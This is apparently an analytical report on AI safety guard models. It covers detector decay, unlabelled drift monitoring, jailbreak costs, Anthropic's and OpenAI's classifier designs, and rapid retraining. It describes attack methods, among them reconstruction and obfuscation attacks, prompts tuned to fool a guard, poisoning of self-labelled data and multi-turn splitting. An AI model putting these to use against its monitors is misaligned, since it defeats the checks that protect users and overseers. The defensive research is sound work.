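The method cannot stop the first successful use of a jailbreak because it needs the assistant's answer. The researchers suggest using it to flag possible new attacks for human analysts, but a 1% false positive rate would give those analysts about 10,000 false alarms per million harmless prompts. The method also depends on the moderation service in the first step, so an attacker who gets the assistant to encode its answer might avoid the check.

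### How the study's limits affect the answer

Most of the study's limits make guards seem to go out of date more slowly than they would against a funded adversary. Most importantly, Piet and colleagues assumed attackers did not know about the detector or did not try to evade it. The people who wrote these jailbreaks were trying to get past an assistant's safety training, so the rise to 5.5% is a side effect of that. An attacker with a copy of an open guard can revise a prompt until the guard passes it. If the operator uses self-labelling, the attacker could also send many such prompts to fill the training data with jailbreaks labelled harmless.

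The study included only jailbreaks written by people because automated attacks were rarer, more expensive and required expertise. Neither the expense nor the need for expertise would stop a funded adversary, so the 9% and 12% detection rates for automated attacks are more relevant to this adversary than the frozen detector's 94.5%.

The restriction to single messages has a similar effect. An attacker can spread a request over several turns, none of which looks harmful alone. The study also covers only general-purpose jailbreaks, although an attacker with one goal can write a prompt that works only for that goal. Active monitoring often misses such prompts because they fail when the software inserts a different request.

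The dates of the attacks also favour the defender. The researchers treated the day each JailbreakChat template had its highest vote count as its first appearance. This leaves out the earlier period when only a few people knew the template, which is when it would be most useful to a funded adversary.

The age of the data could bias the result either way. Early jailbreaks mostly told the model to ignore its instructions, according to *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), and attackers later added disguises, such as pictures made of text characters, and spread attacks over several turns. A detector trained on early 2023 attacks would probably do worse against this wider range. But current guards can train on several years of attacks, rather than the frozen detector's one month, so they may go out of date more slowly against variants of old jailbreaks. New techniques are still a problem for them,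 and *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* describes three that emerged while its guard was in live use.

### Noticing decline without labels

A guard that starts to miss attacks gives no error message. Its operator sees fewer alerts, which could equally mean that there are fewer attacks. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor that looks for changes in the guard's scores without needing to know which prompts are harmful. It compares the most recent 100 or 200 scores with a reference set from normal traffic:

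D = max over s of |F_recent(s) − F_reference(s)|

F(s) is the share of scores at or below s. If 95% of the reference scores are below 0.1 but only 60% of recent scores are, D is at least 0.35. The monitor raises an alarm when D exceeds a threshold set using unchanged traffic.

Leong ran the monitor 800 times on four classifiers, including Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each run had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, such as paraphrased harmful requests or real jailbreaks. The monitor raised an alarm in every run, but Leong counted only 694 of the alarms (87%) as valid. In the other runs, the monitor raised an alarm before the change or also raised one on a control stream with no change. With a window of 100 scores, valid alarms came about 40 prompts after the change on average.

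The test shows that the monitor can detect a sudden change in scores, but not that it can detect a decline in accuracy. Traffic on a real service doesn't switch from entirely harmless to mostly harmful. In a simulation with a constant share of attacks, that share had to reach 20% before the monitor raised an alarm in at least 80% of streams. A method that adds up small deviations over time needed only 4%, and took about 930 prompts to raise an alarm. Leong could not establish how reliable that method is, because it raised false alarms on almost every stream in one of two tests on varied harmless traffic. The 0.01% share in the earlier example of rare attacks is far too low for either method to detect.

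Changes in harmless traffic also cause false alarms, so a guard can go out of date even if attackers change nothing. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, including computer code and creative writing, the monitor's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating it on representative traffic reduced the rate to 2.6%. The guard's own threshold has the same weakness. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that a threshold chosen on curated harmless prompts may produce a very different false alarm rate on real conversations.

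The monitor did worst against attacks tuned to the guard it was watching, missing them in 38 of 40 runs. The attacker had adjusted these prompts until the guard scored them as safe, at around 0.01, like most harmless prompts. Successful attacks are therefore almost undetectable from the scores, and the monitor is weakest against an attacker who can test prompts on a private copy of the guard.

Running a second guard can expose some of these attacks, because a prompt tuned to fool one model may not fool another. Of 49 tuned prompts that a small classifier scored as safe, Llama Guard 3 disagreed strongly enough to raise an alarm on 37. An attacker who has both models can tune a prompt against both at once. Leong tried this on two versions of the same classifier, and it worked on 6 of the 13 prompts that both had originally flagged. A joint attack on two unrelated guards may be harder, but Leong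 did not test that.

A different approach is to monitor a model's internal representations of attacks, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes a detector that alerts the operator when these representations have changed enough to suggest a new source of attacks. The operator would then investigate or recalibrate the guard.

### How often new versions appear

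An operator who relies on the maker for updates may wait months or years. The table counts calendar months and runs to December 2026. Its dates for Granite Guardian 3.1 and 3.3 come from the LLM Reference catalogue's *Granite Guardian Models by IBM Research*. The other Granite Guardian dates come from NVIDIA's *Granite Guardian 3.0 8B*, IBM (2025) and Ollama's *Granite Guardian 4.1*.

| Guard | Releases | Months between releases | Months since the latest |
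|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 3.0: October 2024; 3.1: December 2024; 3.2: February 2025; 3.3: August 2025; 4.1: April 2026 | 2, 2, 6, 8 | 8 |
| Llama Guard | 1: December 2023; 4: April 2025 | 16 for three new versions | 20 |
| ShieldGemma, text | 1: July 2024 | No later text version | 29 |
| Qwen3Guard | September 2025 | First version | 15 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | October 2025 | First version | 14 |
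| Shieldstral | 1.0: August 2026 | First version | 4 |

Meta released versions 2 and 3 of Llama Guard between the two dates shown, so a new version came every five or six months on average until April 2025, and none has come out since. IBM has updated its guard most regularly, but the time between updates has grown from two months to eight.

If these guards declined at the same rate as the frozen detector, their false negative rate would rise by about 5 percentage points over eight months and 12 over 20 months. The 20-month figure extends the trend well beyond the nine months that Piet and colleagues measured, and nobody has measured the decline of these guards. Both increases are much smaller than the 53-point rise in Llama Guard 3's false negative rate when Bassani and Sanchez reworded a single attack.

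A new version may not include defences against new attacks. IBM's main announced addition to Granite Guardian 3.1 was a check for errors when an assistant calls outside software. Version 4.1 is much better than 3.3 at applying user-written criteria, but its F1 score on unfamiliar safety tests fell from 81 to 79, according to Ollama. The makers also appear to time releases to coincide with their main models rather than to respond to new attacks. IBM Research's *Introducing the IBM Granite 4.1 family of models* announced the guard alongside new language, vision and speech models, and Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes Llama Guard 4 as designed to work with the Llama 4 models.

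If a guard model is released every six months and a new kind of attack appears at a random time, the next version comes three months later on average. If the attack stays useful for ten days, there is about a one in 18 chance that a new version arrives in time. Even then, the makers would need to have trained it on the attack within those ten days. An operator who can't wait would have to retrain the guard on a few examples of the attack, or add another defence.

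## What do money and staff buy attackers and AI vendors?

A skilled attacker can usually defeat even well-defended commercial AI systems within hours or days, at a labour cost a small criminal group could afford. AI vendors spend far more than that on testers, engineers and the analysis of live traffic, and this has made jailbreaks take longer to find. Vendors have also published much of their method, so an open project could copy more of the defence than you would expect from the difference in budgets.

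### The price of a jailbreak

The clearest figures come from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which has tested more than 30 leading AI systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares how hard it was to make two systems released six months apart answer requests about biological misuse. The institute's testers needed 10 minutes and an already public jailbreak for the first system, but more than seven hours and a jailbreak they had to invent for the second, about 40 times the effort. Both were universal jailbreaks, meaning they worked across a range of malicious requests. The institute had found at least one universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

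The 40-fold rise applies to one of the most heavily defended subjects. On other subjects the testers often found jailbreaks much faster, even against the same model, and basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. More capable models were hardly any harder to attack. The institute attributes most of the difference between systems to how much work each company put into its defences.

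Later tests gave similar times. The institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for cyber attacks, according to the technology news site The Decoder. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks of that model in every round of testing, often within hours. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports longer times for outside testers who attacked Anthropic's defences. The table converts these times into money at an illustrative rate of $150 an hour.

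| Target | Working time | Labour cost |
|---|---|---|
| First system, biological misuse | 10 minutes | $25 |
| Second system, biological misuse | 7 hours | $1,050 |
| GPT-5.5, cyber attacks | 6 hours | $900 |
| Anthropic, separate input and output classifiers | 27 hours (average of four jailbreaks) | $4,050 |
| Anthropic, exchange classifier | 100 hours (one jailbreak) | $15,000 |

The figures in the table count only the people who succeeded. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a week-long public contest in which 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking a guarded model. Four of them got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions, but only one did so with what Anthropic judged a clear universal jailbreak. At $150 an hour, the contest's total labour would have cost about $555,000 for that one jailbreak. A funded adversary pays close to the table's figures if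 it hires the right expert, but could pay a hundred times more if it hires at random.

Testers also have help that criminals lack. In Anthropic's contest, participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. In the GPT-5.6 tests, the institute could read the safety monitor's reasoning and see its verdicts in real time.

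Some jailbreaks also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two on Claude Opus 4, and its score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. A jailbreak that produces wrong chemistry doesn't help an attacker. But this loss of accuracy is avoidable. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks under the best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's own automated tests, and 83.6% without the jailbreak.

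Other omissions make the table's figures too high. An attacker can reuse a universal jailbreak until somebody fixes the hole, so what matters is the cost per day of access:

cost per day = hourly wage × hours of work / days until the fix

A $1,050 jailbreak costs an attacker about $1,575 per day of use if the vendor fixes the hole in 16 hours, and $105 if the fix takes ten days. Against an open guard whose next version arrives after eight months, it would cost about $4 a day. The defender can therefore raise the attacker's costs by making jailbreaks harder to find or by fixing them sooner. Automation reduces the attacker's labor costs. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

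A funded adversary may not need a jailbreak. OpenAI gives vetted security researchers a less restricted version of its models, and its threat model for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, includes attackers who take over these researchers' accounts. According to OpenAI, Astra completes 2.4% of requests to build a proof-of-concept exploit under the ordinary safeguards and 92% with vetted access. The threat model also includes attackers who split a harmful project into steps that each look permissible and spread them over several accounts. Even an accurate guard cannot detect such a project if it judges one conversation at a time.

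### Anthropic's 2025 classifiers

Anthropic has described its guards in more detail than most vendors have. It built the first version to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It began by writing a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. The list allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas.

Anthropic then had Claude write many example prompts and answers for every kind of content on the list. Software translated some of the examples into other languages and rewrote others in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic trained two classifiers on these examples, one to check prompts and one to check answers. It also included a fixed set of harmless questions from a contractor to reduce mistaken refusals. The training examples therefore came mainly from a written policy and a language model, not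 from customers' conversations.

On 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, the classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They added 23.7% to the cost of computing each answer. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, which could have been chance.

Further testing uncovered two ways around the classifiers. Both worked because one classifier saw only the prompt and the other saw only the answer. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters pieces of a harmful question through something innocent, such as the functions of a computer program, and tells the model to reassemble the question and answer it. In an obfuscation attack, the attacker has the model disguise its answer, for instance by calling chemical reagents "food flavourings", so that it looks harmless to a classifier that has not read the prompt.

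### The January 2026 version

Cunningham and colleagues closed part of this gap with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt while the model is still writing. They did not need to train a new classifier, because the existing input classifier worked when they gave it the whole exchange. But it was a larger model than the old output classifier, so the cost rose by half.

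They reduced the cost with a cascade, in which a cheap first stage checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to an expensive second stage. A false alarm in the first stage costs some computation but does not lead to a refusal, so the first stage can be fairly inaccurate. If c₁ and c₂ are the costs of running each stage once and e is the share of traffic that the first stage passes on, the average cost of an exchange is

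C = c₁ + e · c₂

In the first cascade, c₁ was about a third of c₂ and e was about 10%, so C was 0.43 times c₂. The first stage accounted for 77% of C because it had to process every input.

The final version replaced the first stage with a probe, a very small classifier that reads the guarded model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes each token. Since the model has to compute these anyway, the probe adds almost nothing to the cost. For each token t it calculates

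pₜ = σ(w · aₜ + b)

where aₜ is the list of activations from all the model's layers, w and b are learned weights, and σ converts the result into a probability of harm between 0 and 1. With c₁ close to zero and e at 5.5%, C falls to about 0.055 times c₂, an eighth of the cost of the first cascade.

Training such a probe is harder than the formula suggests, because a harmful answer often begins with several harmless sentences but the training label covers only the exchange as a whole. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on any opening that harmful and harmless answers share. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave most weight to the tokens the probe rated most harmful, so it could give a harmless opening a low score without penalty. They also averaged its raw scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that a single odd word wouldn't get an answer flagged as harmful.

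When the probe passes an exchange on, the system combines both raw scores:

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Combining the probe with the external classifier works better than using either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from human testers, their scores were less closely correlated than those of two external classifiers. The probe alone stopped attacks nearly as well as the larger external classifier, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

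### What the testing showed

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it drew answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (first row = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts by testers | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
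| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier and about 29 times less than Anthropic's implementation of the earlier design. A newer second-stage model and better engineering account for a threefold reduction, so a project that copied only the design might expect a reduction closer to tenfold. In *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic reports that the system adds about 1% to compute when it guards Claude Opus 4.

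The evidence that the final system is harder to jailbreak is weaker than the evidence that it is cheaper. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours, and no universal one. At the earlier design's rate, they would have found three to four high-risk jailbreaks on average. If the two systems were equally hard to jailbreak and every attempt were independent, a difference this large in the new system's favour would occur by chance about one time in seven. Anthropic also changed the testing conditions by raising the top reward to $35,000, replacing four of the eight questions and putting the classifiers in front of different models.

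Participants in the reward programme had found no universal jailbreaks for the cascade without a probe, but expert testers outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A funded adversary is more like those experts than like a typical participant.

The refusal rate is better supported, because Anthropic measured it on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. A rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million queries. If 100 of those million queries were hostile, as in the earlier example of rare attacks, at most one refusal in five would be correct. That is tolerable when the only consequence is a blocked answer. This classifier covers one narrow subject, and a general-purpose guard that also judges harassment, self-harm and fraud has a much harder task.

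### What live traffic gives a vendor

Telemetry helped Anthropic check its classifiers more than it helped train them. Anthropic set the thresholds of the first two designs so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On live traffic, those designs refused 0.073% and 0.038%. The public data overestimated the refusal rate by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6, but gave the right order of magnitude. An open project could set thresholds the same way, though a hospital's or a bank's traffic may resemble WildChat much less than Claude's does.

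OpenAI uses traffic more widely. It tests its monitors on borderline cases from real conversations and on cases its investigators have uncovered. On this deliberately difficult set, the GPT-5.6 safeguards caught 94.8% of the biological cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. A vendor with such a set can find its guard's weaknesses before attackers exploit them. OpenAI also uses records of cybersecurity work on its service to build realistic tasks for training and testing Astra.

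Large volumes of traffic also let vendors measure rare events. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI replayed past conversations with the new model and estimated that harassing content would appear in 8.6 of every 100,000 replies. Most public tests contain only a few hundred or a few thousand prompts, too few to estimate such a rate. The replay covered only ChatGPT users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, so privacy rules limit the data that even a vendor can use.

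A vendor's greatest advantage may be that it can connect jailbreak attempts to an account. Developing a jailbreak usually takes many failures, and each failure on a live service gives the vendor a signal. OpenAI reviews accounts that pass certain risk thresholds and can restrict or ban them. It also applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers high-risk and monitors more of their activity for signs of abuse, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic left its classifiers unchanged during the 2025 contest, but notes that on a real service it could investigate users who repeatedly set them off and then update the classifiers. With an open guard, only the operator has accounts to ban, not the publisher, and the operator may have no staff to review the alerts.

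These companies learned of most of the weaknesses they describe from testing, not from traffic. Anthropic learned of reconstruction and obfuscation attacks from adversarial testing, and the AI Security Institute found the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks by trying to break the system. This pattern is partly due to vendors publishing more about tests than about real misuse. Still, it suggests that an open project short of money should pay for testers before building a telemetry system.

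### What testers and engineers cost

OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours searching for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which would cost about $1 million at an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour. Using one attack from this search, the model solved 10% of the cybersecurity tasks with its safeguards on, and none after OpenAI strengthened them. Four private firms also tested the model for more than a month, and OpenAI fixed everything they reported before launch.

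The AI Security Institute nevertheless expected further testing to reveal jailbreaks similar to the ones OpenAI had just fixed. A vendor's staff can reduce how long each jailbreak works, but there will still be others to find.

Astra provides some evidence that heavier spending makes attacks even harder. Four private firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, even with feedback from the safeguards that is hidden from ordinary users. But OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that obtained help with developing exploits, and the company added defences against them. It also has a team on call around the clock to investigate reports.

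Paying for testing with prizes costs much less than paying wages. Anthropic paid $55,000 to the four people who cleared every level of its contest, or about $15 for each of the 3,700 hours that the 339 participants spent. At $150 an hour, the 1,736 hours of testing on the 2026 system would have cost about $260,000. A little-known open project would probably attract fewer skilled people to a contest than Anthropic would, but a research grant could cover prizes of this size.

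Engineers are harder to replace. *Constitutional Classifiers++* has 29 authors, and about half of them worked on the infrastructure that runs the classifiers. The paper found that bugs in this infrastructure could act as jailbreaks, since even a perfect classifier is useless if the surrounding software doesn't apply its verdict. An open project can test its model but has little control over how thousands of operators install it.

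### Which parts an open project could copy

The parts of these defences differ in what they require.

| Part of the defence | Main requirement | Could an open project copy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Written constitution and synthetic training data | Published method | Yes, with a capable model to write the examples |
| Judging the whole exchange | Published method | Yes, at a higher running cost |
| Two-stage cascade | Published method | Yes, but it needs a collection of attacks to set the first threshold |
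| Probe | Internals of the guarded model | Only if the guarded model is open |
| Search for new jailbreaks | Paid testers | Partly, through grants and prizes |
| Refusal rate on real use | Live traffic | Roughly, from public conversations |
| Investigating and banning accounts | Live traffic and staff | No, only the operator can |

The probe is the most promising option for open projects, because it provides much of the saving and open models expose the activations it needs. By Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, a probe on Google's open 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter guard needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. A small operator who cannot afford a second graphics card for a guard could still run a probe.

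A probe works only with the model it was trained on. OpenAI trains its equivalents separately for each model because activation patterns differ. An open project would therefore need a new probe for every popular open model, and probably for many of the modified versions that users publish. An operator who accesses a closed model through a vendor's interface cannot use a probe.

A guard also cannot stop someone from getting dangerous knowledge out of an open model, because, as the AI Security Institute points out, they can download the model and run it without the guard. A probe can still protect the operator's own service, including any private data and tools that the assistant can use. The main danger to that service is prompt injection, but Anthropic trained and tested its probe on weapons-related content, so an open project would have to test whether the method works as well against injections.

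### OpenAI's internal guard and its open release

OpenAI has both an internal guard, Safety Reasoner, and an open one, gpt-oss-safeguard, so its results allow a rare direct comparison. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports scores on one private test and two public ones. In the private test, each model received several policies at once and scored a point only if its verdict was right under every policy. The public tests use F1 scores.

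| Model | Private multi-policy accuracy | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b, without guard training | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |

Safety Reasoner, the internal model, leads the open ones by 6 to 9 points on the private test. The scoring makes small differences look larger because a model gets credit only if it is right on every policy. If there were five policies and a model's errors on them were independent, Safety Reasoner would be right on about 88% of individual verdicts and the open models on about 86% and 85%. Guard training raised the larger open model's score by 13.8 points, about 70% of the gap between the untrained model and Safety Reasoner.

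The gap almost disappears on the public tests. Safety Reasoner may have an advantage only on policies and content like OpenAI's own, or the public tests may be too easy or too familiar to distinguish between good guard models. Either way, an open project relying on public tests could not tell how far behind it was.

None of the three tests measures resistance to deliberate attack. The most relevant fact on that question is that OpenAI describes the second stage of the monitor guarding GPT-5.6 and Astra as similar to gpt-oss-safeguard. Anyone can therefore download a model similar to one layer of OpenAI's defences, but they have to supply their own first-stage classifiers, testers and account reviews.

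## How fast can an open guard model be updated, and at what cost?

A developer with a confirmed attack and a few dozen examples of it can retrain a small guard in under a day, for roughly $400 to $500 in labour and computing. An operator of a policy-following guard can change its rules in minutes. Both updates have to wait until somebody notices the attack. A new rule also works better against a new kind of harm than against a familiar kind that has been disguised to get past the guard.

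### Retraining on a few examples

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) suggests that developers learn to block each new kind of jailbreak soon after it appears, instead of looking for a guard that resists them all. Starting from one successful jailbreak, a language model summarises the trick and writes up to 1,000 variants that apply it to other harmful requests. The developers then fine-tune the guard on these variants, mixed with harmless prompts, and adjust its threshold to keep the refusal rate roughly where it was.

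Researchers tested updating a guard model from a few examples, using Llama Guard 2 and six kinds of attack, including ciphers and conversations that drift gradually towards a forbidden subject. After the guard had trained on variants of one example of each kind, the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds fell more than 240-fold. For altered versions of the attacks, such as Morse code when the example used a simpler cipher, it fell more than 15-fold.

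The variants accounted for much of the improvement. When the researchers trained the guard on the original examples alone, about 12% of attacks succeeded across both tests, compared with 1.3% when they added 1,000 variants per attack. They also had a language model write text patterns that match the attacks, like the rules of an intrusion detection system. The patterns worked well against the same kinds of attack but much worse against altered versions.

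A success rate of 1.3% is low for a casual user but not for a funded adversary. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 53 attempts. The researchers also chose the altered versions in advance, so nobody was trying to get around the repaired guard.

*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the retraining itself can take very little time and computing power. It uses low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones. Its guard has only 137 million parameters and learns from one prompt at a time. The guard typically needed two updates of 0.6 seconds each to reach its best detection rate on a new attack. Llama Guard 3 8B took about two seconds per update and 27 gigabytes of memory, which is still within reach of a small project. Harmful requests in Zulu or in Base64,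 a text encoding, took longer to learn.

These results leave out an important kind of error, which is blocking harmless prompts that are written like jailbreaks. Every prompt in the updates was a jailbreak, and every harmless prompt in the test was in plain language, so a guard that had learned to block everything written in Zulu would have scored perfectly.

Retraining can also make a guard worse at what it already does well. When Yang and colleagues retrained all of a guard's weights, its F1 score on ordinary prompts was 80, compared with 85 under low-rank adaptation. Mistral AI's developers found no significant overall difference between the two methods when they built *Shieldstral*, so a project would have to compare them on its own model.

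### Sangfor's production loop

The best evidence from live use comes from the Chinese company Sangfor, which sells a guard with 1.7 billion parameters. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* describes the system that has updated this guard since April 2026. Each update has seven steps:

1. **Trigger.** Sangfor's security team confirms that the guard is missing a new jailbreak technique or a new category of harm.
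2. **Evidence.** The team describes the threat, including what should not count as harmful, and supplies at least 30 examples.
3. **Generation.** Language models write about 4,000 samples, half harmful and half harmless. For a jailbreak, they work out the rewriting rules behind the examples and apply them to plain requests from a pool of more than 100,000. For a new category, they write harmless samples on the same topic as the harmful ones, so that the guard cannot succeed by recognising the topic.
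4. **Checks.** Software checks the format of each sample, and a language model checks its label against the team's description. Samples that fail go back for rewriting.
5. **Rebalancing.** The system keeps the samples that the current guard finds difficult and discards many of the easy ones.
6. **Retraining.** The system trains a new guard from the original base model on all the data kept so far. If an update goes wrong, Sangfor can return to the previous version.
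7. **Release.** The new guard goes live if its F1 score on the new threat is at least 95 and its score on every earlier threat has fallen by no more than 5 points. If the new score is below 90, the system generates fresh data. In all other cases it adds a stage of reinforcement learning that penalises missed attacks more than false alarms. After two failures, a person takes over.

The rebalancing step corrects for the direction of the guard's mistakes. Before the updates, the guard missed 57% of requests for help with gambling, but wrongly flagged 67% of harmless role-play. To find such patterns, the system has the current guard judge each new sample eight times. A sample is hard if the guard gets it wrong even once or if its average confidence is 0.8 or lower. For each label y, harmful or harmless, the system keeps

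N_y = H_y + min(ρ_y · H_y, E_y)

samples, where H_y and E_y are the numbers of hard and easy ones. The ratio ρ_y is 0.5 for the label the guard handles better and 0.25 for the other. If 1,200 harmful samples and 400 harmless ones were hard, the system would keep 1,500 harmful and 600 harmless samples.

In the gambling update, swapping the two ratios raised the false positive rate from 1.5% to 8.0%. But training on all 4,000 samples worked about as well as rebalancing in both updates where Sangfor compared them. Rebalancing mainly keeps the training set small, so a project with spare computing power could skip it.

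A standard update takes about 16 hours: 2 of staff time, 5 to generate samples, 3 to check and rebalance them, and 6 to retrain. Two of the six updates the paper describes in detail needed the reinforcement learning stage and took about 24 hours each. Sangfor's earlier manual process took 40 to 90 hours per threat, and the team could handle at most three or four threats a month.

In its first two months, the system repaired the guard against 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little available text, which the models that write the samples also handle poorly. With only 15 cases, the long-run success rate could be anywhere from about 68% to nearly 100%. The system handles only single requests or single exchanges, so it cannot yet address attacks spread over several turns.

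### Open guards on the same threats

Sangfor tested several open guards on six of the threats, using prompts from live traffic. The table gives F1 scores. "Before" is the version Sangfor released in March 2026, and "after" is the version that followed all six updates.

| Threat | Sangfor, before | Sangfor, after | Qwen3Guard 8B | YuFeng-XGuard 8B | Llama Guard 3 8B | ShieldGemma 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
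| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.2 | 93.4 | 89.0 | 59.5 | 40.0 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 97.9 | 86.3 | 86.5 | 68.3 | 47.9 |
| Mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 97.0 | 77.6 | 78.4 | 52.2 | 31.5 |
| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 99.1 | 21.2 | 10.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Misinformation that risks physical harm | 61.0 | 99.2 | 55.4 | 88.8 | 66.7 | 63.8 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 98.2 | 63.2 | 84.2 | 28.8 | 8.6 |

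The first three threats disguise known kinds of harm, and the last three are new categories of harm. Without any update, Qwen3Guard averaged 86 on the first three and 47 on the last three. Its training had prepared it fairly well for unfamiliar wording but included no information about which additional subjects Sangfor's customers wanted to block.

Local regulation determines some of those subjects. The ten categories in Sangfor's pool of requests, which include "subversion of state power" and "damaging national reputation", reflect the content rules where its customers operate. A guard that scores close to zero on territorial claims does so because it lacks a rule that many operators elsewhere would not want, not because it has fallen behind an attacker.

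The comparison also favours Sangfor's updated guard. Sangfor chose threats that its own guard had missed and then trained it on each one. The traffic mixes Chinese and English, which puts Llama Guard and ShieldGemma at a disadvantage.

Three attacks reproduced from published research provide a fairer test, because Sangfor did not train on them. The updates raised its guard's scores on these attacks from 75, 82 and 71 to 94, 97 and 92. Qwen3Guard, an open guard with no updates, scored 61, 97 and 91, about the same as Sangfor's updated guard on the last two.

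The updates helped much less with threats that Sangfor had not yet trained the guard on. The first five updates raised the guard's score on the mathematical-symbols attack only from 58 to 69. The sixth, which targeted that attack, raised it to 97. An operator who relies on fast updates therefore needs a new one for nearly every new attack technique.

### What one update costs

Retraining Sangfor's guard takes about six hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, or 48 GPU-hours. At the rental price assumed earlier, $1.50 per GPU-hour, that costs about $72. The reinforcement learning stage adds about 64 GPU-hours, which brings the total to about $168. If the rental price doubled, retraining without that stage would cost about $144.

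Labour costs more than computing. Two hours of staff time at $150 an hour costs $300. If each of the 4,000 samples takes 1,000 tokens to write and a commercial model costs $10 per million tokens, generating them adds $40. One update therefore costs about $410, or $510 with the extra stage. One person working throughout the old manual process would have cost $6,000 to $13,500.

Fifteen threats in two months amounts to 90 a year, and updating the guard for all of them would cost $37,000 to $46,000. An open project could cover that with a modest grant. A larger guard would cost somewhat more. If compute scales in proportion to model size, retraining an 8-billion-parameter guard on the same data would take about 230 GPU-hours, or $340.

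Each update also adds 2,000 to 2,800 samples to the training set, so 90 updates would roughly double Sangfor's initial 200,000 records. By the end of a year, each retraining run could take twice as long.

These figures exclude what Sangfor had already paid for, including the labelled records, the pool of requests and the security team that finds the threats. An open project starting from nothing would have to spend much more on these than on any single update.

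### Changing the written policy

An operator of gpt-oss-safeguard or Shieldstral can add a rule that takes effect on the next prompt. OpenAI recommends this approach when a harm is new or changing, or when there are too few examples to train a classifier. It uses its internal version of gpt-oss-safeguard the same way, often starting with strict policies when it launches a model and adjusting them as it learns more about the risks.

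The most favourable evidence comes from a test that Mistral AI built for Shieldstral. It pairs each of 52 narrow categories of harm with a close neighbour. Under a rule against physical violence, for example, the guard should flag a text about an assault but pass one about a kidnapping. Shieldstral had an F1 score of 91.3, and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard had 94.1.

Mistral AI gave the test categories different names and boundaries from those in Shieldstral's training data, but 10 of the 12 broad groups had a rough counterpart in that data, so the scores don't measure performance on entirely new categories. Shieldstral also needed a lot of training to follow new rules. An early version trained only on public data caught 46% of the violations in a similar test. After the developers added 4.4 million synthetic samples that contrast similar categories, it caught 95%.

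*SingGuard* tested the change that matters most for updates, where a new policy forbids something the old one allowed. The best version of its guard labelled only 57% of these items correctly, compared with 72% when the new policy allowed something the old one had forbidden. The guard still partly follows the definition of harm it learned in training, so an operator can't assume it will fully apply a new rule.

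Long policies are harder still. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, wrote 3,000 policies with about 20 rules each and asked models to list every rule that a conversation broke. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, gave exactly the right list in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, 35.3% when they had exceptions and conditions, and 12.9% when the policy used invented concepts.

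This scoring is strict, because one mistake in 20 rules counts as a failure. If mistakes were independent, 54% would mean about 97% accuracy on each rule. But errors add up as a policy grows. Twenty rules that each wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless prompts would together flag about 2% of them, and an operator who adds a rule after every incident could have 20 rules within months.

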